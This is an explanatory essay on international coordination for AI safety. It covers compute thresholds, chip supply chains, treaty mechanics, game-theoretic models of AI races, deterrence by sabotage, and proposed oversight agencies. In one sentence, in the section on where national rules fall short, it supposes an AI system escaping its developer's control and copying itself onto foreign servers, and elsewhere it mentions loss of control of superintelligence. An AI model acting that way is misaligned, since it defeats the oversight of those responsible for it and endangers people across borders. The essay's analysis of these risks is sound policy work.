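# International coordination on AI safety: treaties, agencies and the reach of one jurisdiction's rules

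## Why AI safety rules raise an international problem

International coordination on AI safety is the effort by governments to hold developers of advanced artificial intelligence to common safety rules, wherever those developers work. Such rules might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft or report serious accidents. The more ambitious proposals would limit the size of the models anyone may train. Any government can impose such rules on companies in its own territory. But a handful of countries build the most capable systems and nearly all countries use them, so most governments depend for their safety on rules that other governments must write and enforce.

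### Frontier AI and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise case law and operate a computer, whereas older programs did one job, such as recognising faces. The models that count as frontier change as the technology advances, but legislators need a threshold that companies can identify before they cross it. Several have based theirs on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

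A model's training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the time they run. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts treat as a standard unit, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of that speed, need about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained on that scale. By June 2025 there were more than 30, according to *Data on AI Models*, a collection kept by the research group Epoch AI. A training run a hundredth of that size, at 10²³ operations, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), so a university or a modest company could afford one.

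Training compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. It counts the computation used in training, and better methods produce more capable models from the same amount. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Compute is still useful to regulators because a developer can work out the figure before training starts.

### Where the developers, chips and customers are

Several countries develop AI models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has produced over half of the known models of that size and China a quarter, while the European Union has produced 45 and the United Kingdom 42. Few of these models are near the frontier. Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, has come from the United States since 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with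 the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Some observers think China has nearly closed the gap with the United States in AI. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as all but erased, though one coding test is weak evidence for that. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) in October was also Chinese, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On either reading the lead is a matter of months. Legislatures seldom pass a major law that fast, and treaties usually take even longer.

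Nearly all of these developers are companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry accounts for over 90% of notable models. A state that promises something about frontier AI must therefore make private firms keep the promise.

The computing power is largely American too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. All five are American or have an American parent, though Google DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, so a government can also act on them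 through those providers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes for itself. The imbalance is growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research, put the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker types. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share by ownership even lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

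An advanced chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre, and each of them could stop it. Nvidia designs the leading chips in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC had nearly 70% of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2025, against 7.2% for Samsung, according to *TSMC Captures 70% of Global Chip Market as AI Demand Soars* (2026). Its position in AI is even stronger, since almost all of the computing power behind notable models comes from chips it makes. TSMC in turn depends on a Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TrendForce reported that ASML expected to ship around 65 of its standard model in 2026. China controls some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

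Governments already use these positions. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Dutch government decides which of ASML's machines may leave the country. The restrictions have had an effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But smugglers evade the restrictions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true number could be anywhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Even the strongest national control in the field therefore depends partly on customs officers in other countries.

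AI users are spread far more widely around the world than developers or chips. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%, and the United States ranked twenty-first with 31.3%. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, with more in India than in any other country.

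Paying customers give a government more leverage over a company than free users do. The head of OpenAI's Indian business has said that it is difficult to turn use into subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* judges that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the frontier market; China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what those two earn together. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's stock-market filing. No company would lightly give up a third of its sales, but that third is spread across many countries, and only governments that act together or represent a very large market can threaten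 much of it.

The United States can regulate most frontier AI developers, the cloud services they rent and the chips those services use. China can regulate its own developers and restrict the supply of materials to everyone else. Taiwan and the Netherlands each control one indispensable step in chip manufacturing. Most other governments can only set conditions for products that enter their own markets.

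### Where a national rule falls short

A government's power over AI services within its borders is a weak substitute for authority over the developer. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), and most of them use models trained and tested abroad. A regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta can fine a foreign provider or block its service, but it has no right to enter a data centre in Texas, read the developer's internal test results or halt a training run. It cannot rely on blocking open-weight models either, because copies are already on machines in its own country and the developer cannot recall them.

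Development can also move to another country. Manus, a Chinese AI company, had relocated to Singapore by the time Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion in late December 2025. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* noted a few weeks later that the Chinese government could still block the sale, so relocating does not always free a company from its old government. Business can also shift without any company moving, if strict rules slow one country's developers while their foreign rivals carry on. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in a stock-market filing that tighter regulation in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and scale up faster. The warning is poor evidence of how large the effect would be, because such filings list everything that might go wrong and the company has an interest in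 light regulation. The largest developers would also find it hard to leave the United States, since one that needs a million H100s has few other places to go, and Washington can withhold the chips from most of them. A smaller country, with a few start-ups and little compute, has more reason to fear that its developers will leave.

AI can cause harm outside the country where it is developed or run. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, as Axios reported. An attacker can run such a model in one country against a hospital in another, even if the hospital's country has the strictest AI law in the world. A pathogen designed with a model's help can also cross borders, as can a system that escapes its developer's control and copies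 itself onto foreign servers. A country's safety therefore depends on the place with the weakest safeguards where somebody has a sufficiently capable model, and its own legislature has no authority there.

### Treaties and soft law

Governments that want a common rule can make it binding or non-binding. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law once it is in force for them. Soft law covers declarations, codes and commitments that states or companies endorse without a legal obligation to follow them. States often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations rather than creating duties, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). Soft law can become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began as soft law in 1948, and its provisions have since become customary law, the body of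 rules that states come to treat as obligatory through long practice.

A treaty becomes binding in stages. A state usually signs first. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The state then consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, typically after a fixed number of ratifications, and binds only the states that have consented. A state may attach a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state, if the treaty allows it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, according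 to WUNRN's *Terms for UN Member State Treaty Actions, as RESERVATIONS* (2013), which draws on the UN's own glossary. A state can also withdraw, usually after a period of notice.

The Paris Agreement on climate change moved quickly from signature to entry into force. The United States signed on the opening day in April 2016 and formally joined in September. The agreement entered into force that November, thirty days after at least 55 parties with at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. States cannot attach reservations. They can withdraw on a year's notice once they have been parties for three years. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined three months later and gave notice again in January 2025.

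### Two routes to common rules

States can negotiate common rules for frontier AI by agreeing on a text that each applies at home. One jurisdiction's rules can also spread to others that never agreed to them.

A negotiated rule gives every party a say and lets each demand something in return. It can cover matters that no market regulator touches, such as how a state's own army uses AI. But it needs consent, and the consent of the United States and China matters more than that of all other states combined. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data shows that these two countries account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind frontier models, so an agreement between them would cover almost all current frontier training.

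One jurisdiction's rules can spread to others without a treaty. A jurisdiction with a large market can set conditions for entry, and a company may find it cheaper to meet them worldwide than to keep a separate product for each country. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect when the rules are European. Other legislatures may also copy the text of the rules. A state that controls the supply of chips could also sell them only to buyers who accept its safety terms.

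India's government has good reasons to prefer negotiating a treaty. The country has more ChatGPT users than any other but none of the leading frontier developers, and treaty talks would give it a say that its small share of subscriptions does not. Until such talks succeed, its citizens use products that companies have adapted to the laws of larger or richer markets, and those laws reflect other people's priorities. Stronger governments also end up relying on one jurisdiction's rules, but they do so because those rules are easier to pass than a treaty. The European Union can pass a law with votes from its own institutions, while a meaningful treaty would need the agreement of the United States and China.

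A legislature whose rules affect companies abroad can still weaken those rules without consulting other countries. The rules also bind a foreign company only as far as it wants access to that jurisdiction's market or needs its supplies. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe and trains on Huawei's chips has little reason to follow European or American rules.

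## Why states that share a danger may still not agree, and what makes agreements hold

A treaty could cover a developer beyond the reach of foreign market regulators, provided the developer's own government joins. But governments don't have to join, and members can usually withdraw. Because no authority above states can enforce an agreement between them, it lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of such agreements for environmental treaties, beginning with *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Under this theory, the prospects for agreement are poor for some kinds of danger and fairly good for others, so the prospects for an AI treaty depend a good deal on which kind of danger frontier AI poses.

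### Free-riding among ten states

Suppose that ten identical states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 10 units of benefit, and every state, itself included, gains 3 units from the added safety. Restraint therefore leaves a state 7 units worse off, however many others restrain their developers, because it benefits from their restraint either way. If all ten states reason like this, none restrains its developers and each gets 0, although universal restraint would have given each of them 30 − 10 = 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

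A treaty helps because its members decide together. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) assumes that members do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If a treaty has k members, restraint gives each of them 3k − 10, which is positive only if there are at least four members. Three members would get −1 each, so they would not restrain. Four members get 12 − 10 = 2 each. None of the four will leave, because the remaining three would then stop restraining and the leaver would get 0. No outsider will join either, because it already gets 12 and would get only 15 − 10 = 5 as a fifth member. The outsiders are free-riding, which means they benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves. The ten states together get 80, compared with 200 under full cooperation.

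States deal with each other for decades, so they can threaten to retaliate against a state that cheats. Barrett asked whether they would carry out the threat. Under the rule he studied, if one state cheats, the others suspend their own restraint until the cheat has restrained alone for a period. During that period, each of the others gets a payoff of 3. In a group of four, forgiving the cheat and resuming at once would give them only 2 each, so they prefer to punish. In a group of ten, forgiving would give them 20 each, so they would forgive, and a state tempted to cheat knows this. The largest group that can sustain full cooperation is again four, and Barrett proved that no other punishment rule does better under his assumptions.

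The number four comes from the costs and benefits in the example. If restraint cost 28 instead of 10, all ten states would join, because without the tenth, the other nine would each lose 1 and abandon the treaty. But each of the ten would gain only 2. Barrett found this pattern across his model, with treaties attracting nearly every state when cooperation offers little gain and only a few when it offers a lot.

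### When one reckless state endangers everyone

In that example, each state's restraint makes everybody a little safer, whatever the others do. But if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, one reckless state out of ten removes the benefit of the other nine states' restraint. Suppose universal restraint is worth 20 to each state, anything less is worth nothing, and restraining still lowers a state's payoff by 10. A state that restrains gets 20 − 10 = 10 if all the others do the same, and −10 if even one does not. A state that defects gets 0. If p is the chance that all the others restrain, a state should restrain when 20p − 10 is above 0, or when p is above one half.

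No state can free-ride here, because a state that defects destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy. If every state is careful, that outcome is stable without any punishment, but it is also stable for every state to be reckless, because none wants to be the only careful one. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

The trust required grows quickly with the number of states. If there is only one other state, it must be more than 50% likely to show restraint. If there are nine others acting independently, each must be about 93% likely to show restraint, because the chance that all nine do is then 0.93 to the ninth power, or just over 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020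 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental work) in 37 countries. A government that had to rely on 36 others would need each to be about 98% reliable. As long as the United States and China dominate frontier training, the number of states that must trust each other is much closer to two.

### Which of these problems AI poses

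Much of AI safety resembles the free-riding example. A country that makes its developers guard against criminal use of their models reduces cyberattacks everywhere, including in countries that did nothing. Researchers disagree mainly about the most extreme danger, which is that somebody builds a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and loses control of it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models a race between two countries in which exactly one develops AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of moving faster, both tend to accelerate, even though both might be better off slowing down together. When the perceived risk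 outweighs that advantage, cooperation becomes more stable.

Others think the risk already makes the race a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state does better by holding back as long as its rival does, because a race could end in war or in loss of control even for the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes for a state in the same way. From best to worst, they are that neither side races, the state races alone, both race, and the state holds back while its rival races.

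*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, calculates how high the risk must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from doom, and q the chance that the winner's system causes doom. If the rival has paused, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD and pausing is worth 0, so building is worse than pausing when q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

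That formula leaves out how bad losing the race would be, because a state cannot lose to a rival that has paused. But no government can be certain that its rival has paused, and the more it fears losing, the more certain it needs to be. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a probability of 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, then under the post's model a state should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, the figure rises to 71%. So someone who thinks defeat would be a disaster can accept that the race is a trust dilemma and still be reluctant to pause.

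Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a choice between pausing and racing in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measured the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. When two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both states race if the harm is below about 1.6 and face a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser would still get 30% of the winner's benefit, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to catch up. The researchers assumed that both governments agree on the harm from a catastrophe and choose only once. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which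 has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

In all these models, the outcome depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that does so will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk. Evidence of danger that both governments accept could therefore help an agreement more than clever drafting. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that conditions for cooperation can appear once a race model includes catastrophic risks that build up.

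### A race with a single winner

Some people think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others. The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in a blog post that disputes his view, wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because it could use part of its lead to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety.

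Winning an AI race might not bring lasting dominance. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. It is also uncertain whether China is in such a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China might still start racing if it believed that the United States was trying to win.

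*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. When μ is large, capability decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

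Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. Against that, it adds ε/n to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

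| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. With five teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, halving enmity reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

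Surprisingly, teams in the model are most careful when they don't know how advanced any of them is. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is not an argument against inspections, because the teams choose only how careful to be and cannot make agreements. States that have agreed to hold back need to know whether the others are complying, and in a trust dilemma that knowledge makes cooperation possible. If the model is right, the best inspections would reveal whether a state is keeping its promise but as little as possible about how advanced it is.

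### How the Montreal Protocol brought states in

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty required a minimum number of members to take effect, provided payments to poorer countries and limited trade with outsiders.

The protocol took effect in January 1989, under a clause that required at least 11 ratifications by parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. Such a clause protects early members from bearing the burden alone, but it has limited power against free-riders. In the free-riding example, a treaty that needed all ten members would give each state 20 if all joined and 0 if the treaty failed. A state could still gain by refusing, because the other nine would do better to rewrite the clause and go ahead without it than to let the treaty fail.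 They would get 27 − 10 = 17 each, and the state that refused would get 27. The clause works much better in a trust dilemma, because no state gains by holding out and none has to restrain itself until all have committed. An AI treaty that required both American and Chinese ratification would spare each country from binding itself alone, though it would also give each a veto.

Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), concludes that payments to reluctant states have, by themselves, virtually no effect on what an agreement can sustain if it must enforce itself. In the free-riding example, the four members would each gain 3 if a fifth joined, or 12 in total, and the fifth would lose 7, so they could compensate it and still come out ahead. But each of the original four would then do better by leaving, because the other four members would carry on and the leaver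 would get 12.

Payments worked under the Montreal Protocol because countries differed. According to Barrett, rich countries stood to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that each would have banned the chemicals even if no one else had. Their payments made joining attractive to poor countries. Finus and McGinty (2015) found that when states have different costs and benefits, well-chosen transfers can reverse Barrett's pessimistic result. That is encouraging for AI, where a few countries have the developers and most others have little to restrain.

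The protocol also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Suppose that in the free-riding example each member's trade ban costs an outsider 1. An outsider saves 7 by staying out, so it does better to join if there are at least eight members and to stay out if there are fewer than seven. The ban therefore makes joining a coordination problem, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. When Russia threatened to break its commitments under the protocol, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked.

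Most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat hard to believe. Montreal's members had a reason to carry out the threat, because continuing to trade freely would have moved production to countries outside the treaty and undone their efforts, a problem economists call leakage. Barrett doubts that the same method would work for climate change, since making almost anything produces greenhouse gases and customs officers cannot calculate the emissions behind each product. Coercion may also make states less willing to comply voluntarily. *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of individual contracts in which sanctions seemed to have this effect, though people making contracts may be a poor guide to how states behave.

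### Chips and models as a reason to join

AI chips resemble the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol in one important way. A country outside an AI agreement could use the chips to train models that members have agreed not to build, so members would have a safety reason not to sell to it. Only the few governments with leverage over chip production would need to act. Most countries that stayed out would then lack the computing power to train a frontier model.

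The threat is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States would be the main enforcer of the penalty, and Taiwan, which depends on American support for its defence, is unlikely to impose it on Washington. China is already subject to American chip controls, so threatening it with them adds little. Members could instead offer to lift the controls if China joined. That offer loses value as Chinese companies make more chips of their own, and lifting the controls would leave China better equipped if it later broke the agreement.

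The American government might also be reluctant to keep withholding chips. Transformer reports that David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that relaxes controls for commercial reasons will find it harder to convince others that it would maintain them for a safety treaty. Better algorithms may also eventually let developers build dangerous systems with ordinary hardware.

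Access to the best models is another possible reward. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of allied countries build powerful AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to chips and share the economic benefits with countries that sided with it. Authoritarian states would have to move towards liberal democracy to qualify. A safety treaty could instead offer the same reward to states that accept its rules. But a country that lost access to American models could switch to open-weight Chinese ones and end up only some months behind.

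Access to chips and models could be enough to persuade countries without frontier developers to join, because they would give up little by doing so. It could therefore help to widen an agreement that the United States and China had already reached, but it is much less likely to lead those two countries to agree.

### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

Countries might also restrain each other without signing anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power will stand by while a rival builds superintelligence, because the rival could either dominate the others or lose control of it and endanger everybody. They expect states to disable threatening AI projects, and the prospect of such attacks to discourage racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*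 (2025) describes a ladder of escalation from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres, and suggests that such a standoff may emerge by default.

Deterrence is attractive because it needs nobody's consent. But it has to pass the test Barrett applied to treaties, which is whether the country making the threat would carry it out. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they think it unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. Still, they do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

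Even a determined government would find it difficult to time an attack on a rival's AI project. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody can reliably measure how capable an unreleased AI system is. A country that attacked early would start a conflict over a danger that others could not see, and one that waited for proof might act too late. Governments that feared sabotage would also have good reason to hide and protect their projects, which would make the projects harder to judge. The threat of attack would do nothing about the everyday risks of models already in use.

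According to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence and cooperation each make the other more valuable. A treaty could, for instance, define which training runs are forbidden, so that each side knows what might provoke an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend that the United States focus on becoming more resilient and better able to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. Much of that work needs no agreement with China, but it lets whoever is moving fastest set the pace of development.

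## Models for an international AI agency

An agreement between governments usually needs a staff to gather evidence of the danger, write rules precise enough to apply, and check whether members follow them. In spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts.

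People have since used the phrase "IAEA for AI" for very different bodies. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new institutions and sorted them into seven models by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies: a commission to assess the science, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. Several of the researchers who wrote it worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper also found that international organisations had begun to discuss risks and write standards, but did little to oversee or certify anyone.

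### Assessing the science

The least demanding proposals would have an agency report what researchers know and leave the response to governments. Their usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published studies and does no research of its own. Governments nominate the experts. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government delegates and scientists then approve the summary together, line by line, and any change must be consistent with the full report. Governments find it hard to disown the summary because their delegates agreed to every sentence.

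A shared assessment could matter a great deal for AI if cooperation depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be, as the models of an AI race suggest. But Ho and colleagues warn that there is little research on the risks of advanced AI, and no mature discipline like climate science to protect the experts from political pressure. Companies also keep much of the relevant data to themselves. One critic cited by Maas and Villalobos points out that nearly two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC.

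Politics can also stop a panel before it starts. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7 the next year, according to Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, followed a lighter procedure than the IPCC. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback but did not endorse any policy. The report's list of nominators includes China but not the United States. A panel like this can work faster than the IPCC, but no government has to accept its findings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that a separate UN scientific panel released a preliminary report in July 2026.

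### Setting standards and auditing regulators

A standard-setting agency takes technical advice from companies, regulators and researchers, and its members turn that advice into minimum rules. Agreement tends to come slowly, while a frontier model is outdated and widely available by the next year. Ho and colleagues suggest that the agency could work with faster-moving expert bodies, and that a small group of states with frontier developers might have to deal with urgent risks first.

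National regulators must apply the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries. ICAO audits each country's system for overseeing aviation and publishes how well it complies. The audits cover eight areas, including legislation, licensing and the handling of safety problems. ICAO cannot ban an airline, but national governments can. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it may bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. ICAO also helps countries that do badly. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined its staff there to provide training.

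The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work against money laundering and terrorist financing, although no treaty created it. Experts from other governments review a country's laws and judge whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. Many states that are not full members also adopt its standards.

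Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would extend this method to AI. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that certifies countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to license three things:

- the development and release of models above a compute threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP
- the companies that train such models
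- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips

The two numbers are consistent, since 1,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about a month. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal excludes military AI, where its proponents expect agreement to take longer.

### A country that fails its audit

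Suppose a country called Arvenia exports $5 billion of AI services a year, all from one company whose model foreign businesses build into their own products. Arvenia's parliament has copied the international standards into law, so the auditors find nothing wrong with the text. They then find that the regulator applying it has four inspectors, has approved every licence the company requested and has never checked the company's safety tests, so the IAIO refuses to certify Arvenia.

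The refusal hurts the Arvenian company because of other countries' laws. IAIO members stop buying its model. They also refuse products from elsewhere that contain it, so a software firm in a third country replaces the model to keep its customers. Chipmakers in member countries cancel their deliveries, and the Arvenian company can no longer expand its data centre.

Whether Arvenia reforms depends largely on where its customers are. Suppose it makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of exports, and proper regulation would cost $400 million a year. If members buy $4 billion of its services, exclusion costs it $800 million in profit, so reform is worthwhile. If they buy only $1 billion, exclusion costs $200 million, and Arvenia is better off staying out unless it badly needs the chips. If chips are ignored, Arvenia breaks even when members buy $2 billion of its services, or 40% of its exports.

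The pressure to join an international regime grows as more large markets take part, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could be enough to begin.

Arvenia could lower its costs by asking the IAIO to monitor the company, while Arvenian authorities imposed any penalties. If that halved the cost of regulation to $200 million, Arvenia would have reason to reform once members bought 20% of its exports.

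Members might still be tempted to keep buying a cheap and useful model. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that ignored them would risk losing its own certificate. Governments usually need political will to punish a violator, but this rule would make punishment the default, and waiving it would take political will. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. They concede that if a key market left, others might follow.

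The penalty would work much better against Arvenia than against the United States. If the IAIO gave American regulation a failing grade, its members would have to give up most of the world's best models, so they would probably pressure the auditors instead. The proposed board could make a failing grade even less likely. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on it for the states with the most advanced AI industries, partly because those states might otherwise refuse to join. Software, especially an open-weight model, is also harder than an aircraft to stop at a border.

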